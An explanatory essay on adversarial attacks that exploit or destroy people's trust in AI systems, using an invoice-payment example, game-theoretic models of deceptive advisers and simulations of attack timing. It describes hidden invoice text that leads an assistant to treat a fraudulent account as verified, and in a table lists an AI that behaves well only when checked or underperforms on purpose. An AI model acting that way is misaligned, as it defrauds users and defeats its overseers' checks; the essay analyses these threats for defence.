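# Adversarial attacks on human trust in AI systems

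## What it means to attack a user's trust

Adversarial attacks on human trust are attempts to cause harm through the person who uses an AI system. The adversary needs this person either to accept a wrong output or to give up on a system that works well. Either result depends on what the person has already seen the system do, so these attacks run over a series of interactions, whereas most attacks on AI models aim at a single wrong output. They fall between computer security, which has a large literature on how to make models err, and human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), which has decades of work on when people trust automation and when they stop watching it.

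A clerk at a small firm might pay suppliers with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant reads each invoice, compares the bank account on it with the firm's supplier file and prepares a payment, which the clerk approves or rejects. For the first few weeks the clerk also checks the supplier file. The payments are about $500 each and all correct, and by the two-hundredth the clerk checks only the name and amount before approving. Then a $10,000 invoice arrives on which a fraudster has put a new account number and a line of hidden text that makes the assistant treat the number as already verified. The clerk approves the payment, but would probably have caught the fraud in the first week, when still checking the supplier file.

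The new number and the hidden text are perturbations, which are changes that an adversary makes to an input, an output or an explanation. The scheme is a build-then-exploit attack, in which the adversary lets trust grow, or helps it grow, and then uses it to get a harmful output accepted. In this case the trust came from two hundred earlier honest payments, so the fraudster did nothing to build it. A trust-destroying attack aims for the reverse. For example, someone with a grudge against the assistant's maker might send in garbled invoices so that the assistant fails conspicuously until the firm goes back to typing payments by hand.

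### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a user's belief that a system will give good results, while reliance is the act of accepting its output, with or without checking it. The distinction comes mainly from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They treat trust as an attitude towards a machine or another person when the outcome is uncertain and the person trusting has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. The other much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by placing perceived risk between attitude and intention, so that people weigh their attitude against the risk they see and then decide. The clerk can therefore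 act differently at $500 and at $10,000 while holding the same opinion of the assistant.

Trust and reliance can also differ for more ordinary reasons. A clerk who thinks poorly of the assistant may approve whatever it prepares because forty invoices are waiting at the end of the quarter, while another who thinks it excellent may check every line because the auditors insist. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on among the factors that intervene between trust and reliance. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies correlating the two and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. This leaves open whether one person's reliance rises as that person's own trust rises, which is what a build-then-exploit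 attack needs. Surveys of attitudes are even less direct evidence about reliance. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI, based on a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, but a fraudster could learn very little from this about whether the clerk will open the supplier file.

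Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on a given task. Too much trust tends to lead to overreliance, where the user accepts outputs they should reject, and too little tends to lead to underreliance, where the user rejects outputs they should accept. Lee and See give examples of both, none of which involved an attacker. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

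The phrase "on the task at hand" makes that definition hard to apply. A clerk who puts the assistant at 99 percent after two hundred correct payments has judged the record fairly. But the record consists of small payments that nobody had tampered with, and the adversary chooses which payment to tamper with. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. A clerk whose trust has low functional specificity will apply the same 99 percent to the $10,000 invoice without any evidence to support it.

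Complacency is a decline in checking after a system has worked well for some time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, links it to attention. The review reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, affects experts as well as novices, and is not overcome by simple practice. If so, a system's good record may not be enough to make its user complacent. A clerk who only approves payments might stay careful longer than one who also answers the phone.

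### When such an attack succeeds

The standard attack on a model is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model makes a mistake. Researchers usually count the attack as a success as soon as the model's output is wrong. In the payment case, that happens when the assistant prepares the transfer, even though the money is still in the firm's account.

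Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, write the longer chain as

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

where x is the input, ŷ the model's answer, e the explanation that comes with it, H the human and y_h the human's final decision. An adversarial example succeeds when ŷ is wrong. An attack on the human and the AI together succeeds only when the error survives as far as y_h. The same three researchers had made the point a year earlier: for Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, an attack that fools the model is "only halfway successful", and an analysis that ignores what the human does next will overstate the damage. Their illustration is a car that misreads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit. A driver who is watching the road brakes. Even a driver who never saw the sign may notice the car accelerating towards a junction and brake too.

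In the 2026 paper, the adversary can change only the explanation, not the question or the answer. The attack succeeds if users keep trusting a wrong answer. This is a sensible measure, but trusting a wrong answer does not always lead to a wrong decision, for the reasons Patton and Wickens give.

Wrong outputs also affect the user's trust, an effect that doesn't appear when a model is attacked without a user. In the position paper, Fan and colleagues describe a self-limiting loop in which each error the user notices lowers trust, until the user stops relying on the model and the attacker can no longer influence any decision. This loop works against the invoice fraudster, who therefore has a reason to attack rarely. An attacker who wants the firm to abandon the assistant is trying to trigger the loop, and doesn't need any wrong payment to go through.

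### Who the adversary is

Four kinds of adversary could carry out either attack on the clerk, with very different means.

| Adversary | Controls | Can observe | Exploiting the clerk's trust | Destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who alters inputs | Invoices, emails, web pages or images that the system reads | Often only results, such as whether money arrives | Hides text in a large invoice | Floods the system with invoices it will misread |
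| Someone who has compromised the system or its supplier | The model, its training data, its instructions, or the software between model and screen | Possibly the log of approvals and rejections | Rewrites the explanation so that a wrong account looks verified | Corrupts the supplier data so that errors multiply |
| A dishonest operator | The whole product, including the interface | Everything the clerk does in it | Gives sound advice for months, then steers the firm to an overpriced lender | Makes a rival's tool perform badly inside its own product |
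| The AI system itself | Its outputs and the tools it may use | The conversation, and any logs or memory it can read | Performs well under checking and differently without it | Produces poor work on a task so that people stop assigning it |

ATLAS, a list of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes both goals. *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation* covers prompts that make a language model's response look trustworthy by altering its wording, links, citations or recommended next steps. *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers adversarial inputs that reduce confidence in a system over time, until the victim has to pay for repairs and do the system's work by hand. *Erode Dataset Integrity* involves poisoning data to similar effect. These entries describe techniques but do not show that anyone has used them successfully.

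*When AI Persuades* gives the most concrete account of how an adversary inside the system could attack, through malicious fine-tuning (further training that changes how the model behaves), poisoned data, or middleware that rewrites the text before it reaches the screen. In one of its scenarios, a hospital tool's prompt templates and explanation style are configured centrally, so one change reaches every clinician. In another, an intruder can rewrite a financial assistant's explanations without access to the model. The adversary may also get in through a supplier. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the supply-chain risk as compromised tools, prompts, plugins or agents that alter behaviour or expose data.

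The list in that headline comes from OWASP, a community of software-security practitioners, and covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes an entry for "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. Any adversary in the table could exploit this weakness. Another entry, on rogue agents, covers cases where the AI system is itself the adversary, with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Whether or not such a system has intentions, what matters to the user is that its behavior changes with how closely anyone is checking. The announcement presents the list as a response to real incidents and names one for six of the ten entries, but not for trust exploitation.

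The more an adversary can observe, the better it can time an attack. Fan and colleagues simulate an attacker who knows everything about the model and how the user decides when to rely on it, but who cannot corrupt the user's own judgement. An operator with full logs might know nearly that much. The invoice fraudster sees almost nothing, and has to guess that a firm that has used its assistant for a year no longer checks it very carefully.

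### The central claim and its arithmetic

The position paper's central claim is that users relax their checks if the model is accurate on the first few tasks, so a significant error can then pass unnoticed and a minor perturbation can become a high-impact failure. The paper gives no citation for this claim.

1. Early accuracy raises reliance.
2. Reliance lowers checking.
3. Lowered checking lets a harmful error through.

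Studies commonly find that people trust a system more as it proves accurate, and Fan and colleagues cite half a dozen of them, though this finding does not imply that trust grows within "the first few tasks". Whether reliance leads people to check less has been studied less than one would expect. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* notes that findings on how trust affects attention are scarce. Earlier work by the same researchers had suggested that people look less at automation they trust more, but nobody had formally analysed those data.

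The last link holds only for errors that checking would have caught. If the fraudster had also changed the account number in the supplier file, even a suspicious clerk would have found that the two numbers matched and approved the payment, whether in the first week or the fortieth. Early accuracy therefore helps the adversary only with errors that a careful look would catch and a quick look would miss.

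The size of the effect is easier to see as a product:

expected harm = chance of reliance × chance that the error is missed × stake

The chance of reliance is the chance that the clerk acts on the assistant's output instead of working out the payment alone. The chance that the error is missed is the chance that, when the clerk relies on the output, any checking that still takes place fails to catch the error. The stake is how much the firm loses if the decision is wrong, measured in units of $500, so the $10,000 invoice is 20 units. All the probabilities below are invented.

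| Clerk | Payment | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | Small | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Wary | Large | 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 | 4 |
| Relaxed | Small | 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.855 |
| Relaxed | Large | 0.95 × 0.9 × 20 | 17.1 |

The same wrong output, an altered account number, costs the firm an expected $100 at the top of the table and $8,550 at the bottom, about 85 times as much. Most of that difference comes from the size of the payment, which multiplies the harm by 20, while the clerk's shift from wary to relaxed multiplies it by a little over 4. A fraudster who attacks the first large invoice, while the clerk is still careful, already gets 4 units. So on these numbers, the build-up of trust matters a good deal less than the 85-fold difference suggests.

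However, firms often hand over larger tasks only after a system has done well on smaller ones. If the clerk's manager would never have let a new assistant handle a $10,000 payment, then the case of the wary clerk and the large payment does not arise, and the factor of 20 is partly a product of trust too. How far this objection applies depends on how the organisation delegates work, and can't be determined from the formula.

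The harm from a trust-destroying attack is the total value of the good outputs that the user rejects or never asks for across all later tasks. An attack can cause this harm even if no single task has high stakes.

### When a small change should do great harm

The claim and the formula together suggest five conditions under which a minor perturbation should turn into a high-impact failure. They are hypotheses.

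- Reliance is high at that moment. A high average is not enough if the user happens to be doing this particular task alone.
- The user is checking less than before. Complacency is one cause, but an adversary can get the same result without earning any trust. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* includes flooding a human reviewer with trivial actions by an AI agent that each need approval. A hurried clerk may check as little as a complacent one, and deadlines can do this with no adversary involved.
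- The stake is above those on which the system earned its trust.
- The error is hard to see in whatever check the user still makes. A wrong account number passes a clerk who looks only at names and amounts; a misspelt supplier might not.
- The harm is irreversible, or the user discovers it late. Late discovery also keeps the self-limiting loop from starting, because the user's trust does not fall and the adversary can strike again.

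The condition on the stake is the most likely to fail, because a large sum gives the user a reason to check more carefully. In their position paper, Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people become more willing to use AI when errors have serious consequences. They also expect users to inspect outputs more closely in such cases if there is time, and one of their examples is financial approval, the clerk's job. The same person could consult the assistant more on large payments and also check its answers more carefully. The jump in stake would then raise the last factor in the formula but lower the one before it, and the attack might do no better than a series of small thefts. Under time pressure, as in emergency triage or real-time trading, Fan and colleagues expect people to skip verification even when the risk is high.

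### How little research there is

Fan and colleagues measured how often research on adversarial attacks considers the human at all. They started from a list of adversarial-example papers maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, which has 9,275 entries for 2021 to 2025, and kept the papers whose title or abstract contained at least one keyword such as "human", "trust", "behavior" or "confidence". This still left 5,719 papers, probably because machine-learning papers often discuss the behaviour and confidence of models. They then used a language-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to score how similar each abstract was to written descriptions of six human-related topics. After they applied a similarity threshold of 0.4 and checked the results by hand, nine papers remained, about one in a thousand of the original list.

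Four of the nine concern trust in AI systems, two concern human perception, and three concern ethical and social implications. None is categorized under effects on decision-making, usability or humans in the loop.

The figure is good evidence that one field has neglected the subject, but it is a poor estimate of how much is known overall. It excludes any paper whose abstract scored 0.39, even if the paper was relevant. The list gathers preprints on adversarial machine learning, so it was unlikely to include work from human-factors journals, where most research on complacency appears. The count for 2021 is zero, although the position paper cites a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues that tested both human readers and a diagnostic model on adversarial medical images.

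## The game theory of a dishonest adviser with a good record

Economists modelled the build-then-exploit attack decades before AI assistants existed. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies an agent who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Only behaviour can reveal those motives, so an adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. This gives honest advisers a reason to be reliable, and dishonest ones too, until they can gain more by deceiving the agent than by keeping the agent's trust.

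In these games, the adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to decide badly. Each round, the adviser learns a fact that the listener cannot see and reports it truly or falsely. The listener acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. Because friends never lie, a single lie reveals that the adviser is an enemy, and later reports are useless to the listener. The enemy can therefore deceive the listener only once and has to choose when, since some rounds matter more than others. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, conclude from Sobel's work that enemies have a reason to act like friends, and that partnerships last until one party exploits the other's trust.

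*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) gives a wartime example. German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept transmitting to Moscow over their sets. Some of the messages were accurate and important, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a false one could do real damage. The scheme did not quite succeed, because Moscow learned that the Germans controlled the transmitters from the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, who got word out, rather than from the messages themselves.

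### Two rounds, worked through

Suppose there are two rounds, with stakes of 1 and 10. The listener gains the stake by following true advice, loses it by following false advice, and gets nothing by ignoring the advice. An enemy adviser's payoff is the negative of the listener's. To follow the advice, the listener needs the probability that it is true to be at least 0.5. The listener initially thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the adviser is a friend.

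In round two, the last round, an enemy lies because it has no future gains to protect, so the advice is true only if the adviser is a friend. If an enemy lies in round one, it gains 1 and the listener ignores it afterwards. If it tells the truth, it loses 1 but can gain 10 in round two, for a total of 9, so every enemy tells the truth in round one. Friends do too, which means a clean record leaves the probability that the adviser is a friend at 0.6. The listener therefore follows the advice in round two as well, and an enemy gains 10 by lying.

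The listener made no mistake by following both reports, which is the best available policy even though it goes badly wrong four times in ten. Over the two rounds, the listener gains 11 by following a friend and loses 9 by following an enemy, so the average payoff is 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3. Following only the first, safe report yields 1, and ignoring both yields 0.

Whether the enemy waits to lie depends on how much the stakes rise. With stakes s₁ and then s₂, and a listener who will follow both times, waiting earns the enemy s₂ − s₁ and lying at once earns s₁, so waiting is better only if the second stake is more than twice the first. If the stakes were equal, the enemy would lie immediately, and the listener would be rid of him after losing only the first stake. The invoice fraudster gave up nothing to build the clerk's trust, so any larger invoice is worth waiting for.

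A more suspicious listener changes the result. Let the starting probability be 0.4. If every enemy were honest in round one, the probability would stay at 0.4, the listener would ignore the second report, and the enemies would have given away 1 for nothing. If every enemy lied in round one, a clean record would be proof of friendship, and any enemy who broke ranks and told the truth could collect the 10. The stable pattern lies between these, with enemies honest two thirds of the time:

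0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5

Out of 100 advisers, 40 are friends and 60 are enemies. Twenty of the enemies lie in round one, and the listener stops following their advice. That leaves 80 advisers with clean records. Half of them are enemies, so the listener is only just willing to follow their advice.

A listener at exactly 0.5 is indifferent between following the report and ignoring it. Enemies are willing both to lie early and to wait only if the listener follows the second report one time in five. Waiting then earns them an average of −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1, the same as an early lie. The enemy's expected payoff has therefore dropped from 9 to 1, entirely because of the listener's opinion before the first report.

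Salonen and Wiberg work through a longer case, closely based on one by the economists Kreps and Wilson. Five times in a row, a board chooses between a safe candidate worth 0.5 and a second candidate worth 1 if he pursues the policy the board likes and 0 if he doesn't. The board puts the probability that the second candidate is the good type at one third, so if it were hiring only once it would take the safe one. Over five rounds it does better to hire the second candidate, because even the bad type behaves well for most of them. He does so for certain in the first three rounds and half the time in the fourth. After four good rounds, the board's belief that he is the good type has risen from one third to exactly 0.5. The board can expect about 4.2 over the five rounds, against 2.5 from the safe candidate.

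### What a clean record is evidence of

The same calculation gives a general rule. The odds that an adviser is a friend, after a clean record, are the odds beforehand divided by the share of enemies who would also have kept their records clean. From a starting probability of 0.4:

| Enemies who stay honest so far | Probability of a friend after a clean record |
|---|---|
| All | 0.40 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 |
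| One third | 0.67 |
| One in ten | 0.87 |
| None | 1.00 |

A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest adviser would have a worse one. A longer record is stronger evidence only if the extra rounds give dishonest advisers more chances to slip up or lose patience.

The same rule applies to the clerk's two hundred correct payments. They are strong evidence that the assistant isn't careless, since a system that got one payment in twenty wrong would have about one chance in 28,000 of making two hundred without an error. But they are no evidence against the possibility that someone is waiting for a large invoice before cheating, because the record would look the same either way.

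There is a case for letting stakes grow, even though it gives the enemy something to wait for. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game in which one of the parties chooses how much rides on each round. In this game the adviser's aims are known, and the person who receives the advice and decides may be biased. If the possible conflict is large, the stakes start small and grow in the equilibrium that is best for both parties. An equilibrium is a pattern from which neither party gains by departing alone. The larger the conflict, the smaller the start and the faster the growth. The prospect of bigger decisions gives the biased party a reason to behave now, so the adviser keeps sharing information. The paper does not show that the result carries over to a biased adviser. If it does, a firm that starts its assistant on small payments encourages good behaviour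 in the early rounds but postpones the risk to the last and largest ones.

### Honest mistakes and the on-off attack

The model so far assumes that a single false report exposes an enemy, which fits AI systems poorly because they also make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, in this case insiders and market gurus who can move prices with their announcements. Since an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders, which removes the profit from lying.

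A reasonable listener has to forgive some wrong reports, as an invented example shows. Suppose friends are wrong 10 percent of the time and the listener thinks enemies are wrong 20 percent of the time. One wrong report halves the odds that the adviser is a friend, lowering a probability of 0.6 to 0.43. Each correct report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, so six correct reports bring the probability back to about 0.6. An enemy who knows this can lie once, give six correct reports, and then lie again.

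Computer-security researchers call this an on-off attack. They encountered it in wireless sensor networks, in which many small devices take measurements and pass them along by radio. An attacker may capture some of these devices, or nodes, so the network keeps a trust score for each one based on its past behavior. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes nodes that behave well or badly depending on the opportunity and remain trusted throughout. If the network trusted any node with at least eight good actions in its last ten, a captured node could misbehave twice in every ten actions indefinitely, and could save those two for the messages that matter most.

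A trust system could counter the attack by never forgiving errors, but a node that dropped a message because of radio interference would then lose its standing permanently. Many systems therefore include a redemption scheme, which lets a node earn back its score. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) examine the weaknesses of such schemes and propose one meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice. They report that it does better in a simulated sensor network. The other paper's proposal, O2Trust, counts a node's whole history of misbehaviour against it. Both proposals make the attack harder, but neither can determine a node's motive from a pattern of errors that an honest node might also have produced.

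### Capping influence by what an adviser has earned

Another approach limits what any adviser can do, without trying to tell friends from enemies. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a short 2008 letter by Resnick and Sami, summarises the influence limiter, an algorithm they had published the year before. It is designed for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. Such systems attract paid and fake ratings. For example, a side market developed around the news site Digg, where people could buy votes for their articles.

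The algorithm keeps an account for every rater. When a rating changes the prediction for the user, the system records the size of the change. If the user later rates the same item, the system credits the rater if the change made the prediction more accurate and debits the rater if it made it less accurate. On the next item, the rater can move the prediction only so far that the greatest possible damage stays within the credit earned to date plus a small allowance, c/n, where the designer picks c and n.

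The guarantee is that an attacker with at most n fake identities cannot cause more than c of immediate damage (added prediction error), summed over all items. It requires some mild technical assumptions about the attacker's strategy but none about how many raters are honest.

The limiter caps harm net of help, so a rater with 3 units of credit and an allowance of 0.1 can do up to 3.1 units of harm on the next item. Build-then-exploit attacks are still possible, but the attacker must first give help worth nearly as much as the harm. In the two-round example, an enemy adviser whose help in round one was worth 1 could do only a little over 1 unit of harm in round two, compared with 10 without the limiter, and would roughly break even.

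The drawback is that a friend has no more influence than that in the round worth 10. Resnick and Sami prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The amount of information their algorithm discards from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c, and any algorithm with the same guarantee must discard an amount of that order in the worst case. An informed rater looks like a lucky guesser until many ratings have come in, so a system that is safe from guessers must be slow to give experts influence. It also follows that no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited fake identities.

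Applying this guarantee to supplier payments instead of film ratings would strain several of its assumptions. The system can debit a rater only after the user has rated the item and found the prediction wrong, so if nobody discovers a payment to a false account for a year, the adviser loses no credit for it during that time. The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. Resnick and Sami leave open the case of an attacker who enters a rating now to distort later predictions, and they consider this threat more acute in recommender systems than in markets, because anyone who knows the algorithm can foresee the effect. Finally, the bound adds up prediction error over items without weighting each item by what a mistake would cost. Unless the designer builds the stake into the measure of error, an adviser could earn credit on $500 decisions and use it on a $10,000 one. A ceiling on what an assistant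 may pay without a second signature is cruder, but it is set in dollars and so takes the size of a payment into account.

Credit also depends on improving the result. If the clerk would have paid all two hundred invoices correctly without help, the assistant has saved time but prevented no errors, and under a strict reading of the rule it would still have earned almost no credit. By that standard, convenient systems have not earned most of the trust people place in them.

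### Whether people reason like these listeners

The listeners in these models know that enemies exist, have an estimate of how common they are, and work out what an enemy would do in each round. Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people reason this way. Their participants played a twenty-round version of Sobel's game in which the fifth round counted five times as much as each of the others. In the main version, a fifth of the advisers were computer programs that always told the truth. The rest were people, who earned more the further the listener's guess fell from the truth. The listeners did not know about this motive, but they knew that the human advisers lied about half the time.

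About 27 percent of the human advisers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. That share is too high for rational play. Among 100 advisers, 20 would be truthful programs and about 22 would be people about to lie, so a listener who understood this would give a clean record little weight in round five. The actual listeners gave it too much. The tactic also earned more than the alternatives, whereas in equilibrium every strategy in use should have earned the same. In the published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) put the share of deceivers at roughly 25 percent and report that most listeners who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution in the key round.

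Ettinger and Jehiel think that about three quarters of the players used a simpler kind of reasoning. Such a listener applies the lie rate of one half to every round. A human adviser would then have a one-in-sixteen chance of giving four true reports in a row, while a program would be certain to do so. After four true reports, the listener therefore raises the probability of facing a program from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/16) = 0.8, and puts the chance of a lie in round five at only 10 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the listener, like the clerk, wrongly assumes that liars do not choose when to lie.

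This suggests that the two-round example, if anything, understates how exploitable people are. Some other results fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that deception should become more common when the key round counts ten times as much instead of five, but it did not. Deception should also have been equally common when the game stopped straight after the key round, but it fell to 5 percent, and Ettinger and Jehiel have no full explanation. Listeners who knew the advisers' motives did no better in their first two games, though they learned something after that. So the theory explains fairly well why the attack can work, but it is poor at predicting how often people will try it or how its success varies with the stakes. Answering those questions takes experiments and models fitted to how people's trust changes in practice.

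The experiment also can't show how a clerk would behave. Its listeners knew that most of their advisers were liars, while someone using a payment assistant may never have considered that it could lie. A listener who sees no chance of an enemy will trust any adviser with a clean record, whatever it recommends. The listeners also couldn't check a report before acting on it; they could only believe the adviser more or less. The game therefore can't test the claim that early accuracy makes people check less.

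Rational behaviour changes when the clerk can check. If opening the supplier file costs $5 of the clerk's time and always reveals a false account number, it is worth opening for a $10,000 invoice whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 2,000. The two hundred payments of $500 provide little evidence about that chance.

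## Simulations of when an attack does most harm

Most people who use a payment assistant probably don't work out what a liar would do, as the listeners in Sobel's game do. They trust the assistant more or less depending on how well it has done so far. Simulations of attacks on trust model this simpler user with a rule that raises or lowers trust after each good or bad result, and are used to find when an attack does most harm. The answer depends on the rule and on seemingly minor choices, such as whether every task counts the same.

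### Two rules for how trust changes

In the Beta model, trust depends on a count of successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat a person's trust as a quantity between 0 and 1 that follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve over that range. Its mean is the predicted trust:

trust = (1 + ws × ns) / (2 + ws × ns + wf × nf)

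Here ns and nf are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and ws and wf are the weights of one success and one failure. Guo and Yang estimate each person's starting level of trust, while the 1 and the 2 come from a simpler version in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which everyone starts at 0.5. If a failure weighs three times as much as a success (ws = 1, wf = 3), ten successes and one failure in any order give a trust level of 11/15, or 0.73.

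Fan and colleagues use a smoothing rule in their 2025 position paper, under which older results gradually lose weight:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest evaluation

The evaluation scores how well the system did on the latest task, and α sets how much of the past carries over. With α at 0.8, the latest evaluation has a weight of 0.2 and one from ten tasks earlier has a weight of about 0.02. The user defers to the AI when the resulting value is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. Fan and colleagues call this value reliance, although it works like trust because it determines whether the user relies on the AI.

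The two rules can give quite different results for the same record. In this comparison, both start at 0.5, the Beta weights are 1 and 3, α is 0.8, and the smoothing rule scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Record | Beta model | Smoothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, then ten successes | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Ten successes, then one failure | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Two hundred successes, then one failure | 0.98 | 0.80 |

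The bottom row matters most to an attacker. Under the Beta model, a clerk who has seen two hundred correct payments still trusts the assistant almost completely after discovering one theft, so the fraudster can soon try again. Under the smoothing rule, two hundred correct payments build hardly more trust than twenty, and a single failure removes a fifth of the clerk's trust however long the record is. A patient attacker therefore has a reason to wait for months before striking under the Beta model, but for only a couple of dozen tasks under the smoothing rule.

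The Beta model has some empirical support. Guo and Yang tested it on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones and reported their trust after every trial. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that update trust linearly, as the smoothing rule does. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did, and trust fluctuated early on before settling. The test was fairly easy because the model received each person's ratings for the first ten trials and every ten trials after that. When it received them only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

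Some participants did not fit the pattern. Four reported almost no trust throughout, which leaves an attacker nothing to exploit, and the trust of others kept fluctuating. Musaffar and colleagues extended the model to teams of three people and an AI. The extended model predicted how much influence the members gave each other less accurately than assuming equal influence did, but an attacker that planned with it still harmed the teams. Guo and Yang also assume that the system's reliability stays constant, which is false during an attack, and that the user learns at once whether the system succeeded, which is false when nobody notices a theft.

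Fan and colleagues chose the smoothing rule without fitting it to human data, and they list its linear form as a limitation. Other researchers use hidden Markov models, in which trust jumps between a few levels that nobody observes directly.

### One attack, early or late

The position paper examines when an attacker should strike in a sequence of ten tasks. On each task, the user either defers, accepting whatever the AI produces, or does the task alone, where the attacker can't affect the result. In the simulations, the error rate is 10 percent for the human, 20 percent for the model without an attack, and 100 percent under a successful attack, assuming such an attack always produces an error. The attack score is the average error over the ten tasks.

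Suppose the attack comes on the first task. The user starts out trusting the AI and accepts the wrong output. The bad evaluation then pushes reliance below the threshold, and the user does the remaining nine tasks alone:

(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19

If the attacker waits for the last task, the user defers to the AI on nine clean tasks and then accepts the attacked output:

(9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28

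Attacking late scores about 50% higher than attacking early, although each plan contains exactly one successful attack, which adds the same 0.1 to both scores. The whole gap of 0.09 comes from the nine tasks without an attack, on which a user who has lost trust makes half as many mistakes as one who still defers to the AI. With no attack at all the score would be 0.20, so the early attack leaves the user slightly better off than no attack would.

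The result also reverses if the model is more accurate than the human. With error rates of 0.2 for the human and 0.1 for the model, the early attack scores 0.28 and the late one 0.19. Fan and colleagues state this condition. They call their choice of a more accurate human a conservative assumption, arguing that people are more likely to be right in tasks such as driving or classifying objects. That may hold for some tasks, but an assistant that is worse than its user at the job offers little benefit except speed. The advantage of waiting here comes from the human relying on a weaker model for nine tasks in a row, not from any growth in trust.

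### More than one attack

With two attacks to place, the same reasoning gives these scores:

| Attacked tasks | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First two | One attack succeeds, then the user works alone | 0.19 |
| Last two | The ninth task goes wrong, and the user does the tenth alone | 0.27 |
| First and last | Both succeed, if the user has begun to defer again in between | 0.29 to 0.35 |

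The bottom score, for attacking the first and last tasks, depends on how soon trust returns. It is 0.35 if the user defers again from the third task and 0.29 if the user doesn't defer again until the ninth. When two attacks are consecutive, the second is wasted because the user is already doing that task alone. Attacking the last two tasks even scores a little less than attacking only the last. Unlike the one-attack result, the advantage of attacking first and last holds when the model is the better judge. That plan still scores 0.29 to 0.35, and the next best of the three scores 0.28.

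However, the score of 0.19 for a single early attack assumes that trust never returns, while the first-and-last plan works only if it does. If trust can return by the third task, a single early attack scores 0.27, almost as much as a late one. If it can't, the attack on the last task fails and the first-and-last plan's score drops to 0.19.

Fan and colleagues then simulated sequences with zero to ten attacks. The score was highest with two attacks, and levelled off or fell beyond two or three. This pattern reflects their self-limiting loop, which depends on the user noticing each error immediately. If invoice thefts are discovered only at the annual audit, the attacker gets more money from ten thefts than from two.

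The sensitivity tests varied the model's accuracy, the human's accuracy, both together, and the threshold for deferring. Scores rose when either the model or the human was less accurate, and human accuracy had the stronger influence. A low threshold also made the user more vulnerable. Part of the accuracy result is unrelated to attacks, because the score counts every error, whatever its cause. A user who always defers to a model that is right 20 percent of the time scores 0.8 with no attacker present. The threshold result is more informative. A user who defers even at very low reliance keeps accepting attacked outputs, so more attacks cause that user more harm.

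### Checking the printed values

None of those tests varies α or the evaluation scores, and a hand calculation suggests that the results are very sensitive to both. The derivations assume a low α, so one bad result is enough to lower reliance sharply. The simulations set α at 0.8, which gives the latest result only a fifth of the weight. They start reliance at 0.8 and set the threshold at 0.7.

The paper describes the evaluation scores in two ways. In its account of the main simulation, the scores depend only on whether the user trusts the AI, not on whether there is an attack. They lie between 0.7 and 1 if the user trusts it and between 0 and 0.3 otherwise. If only these scores change reliance, a user who starts at 0.8 can never fall below 0.7. Every attack would then succeed, and ten attacks would do more harm than two. This contradicts the published result, so the code presumably differed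 from this account.

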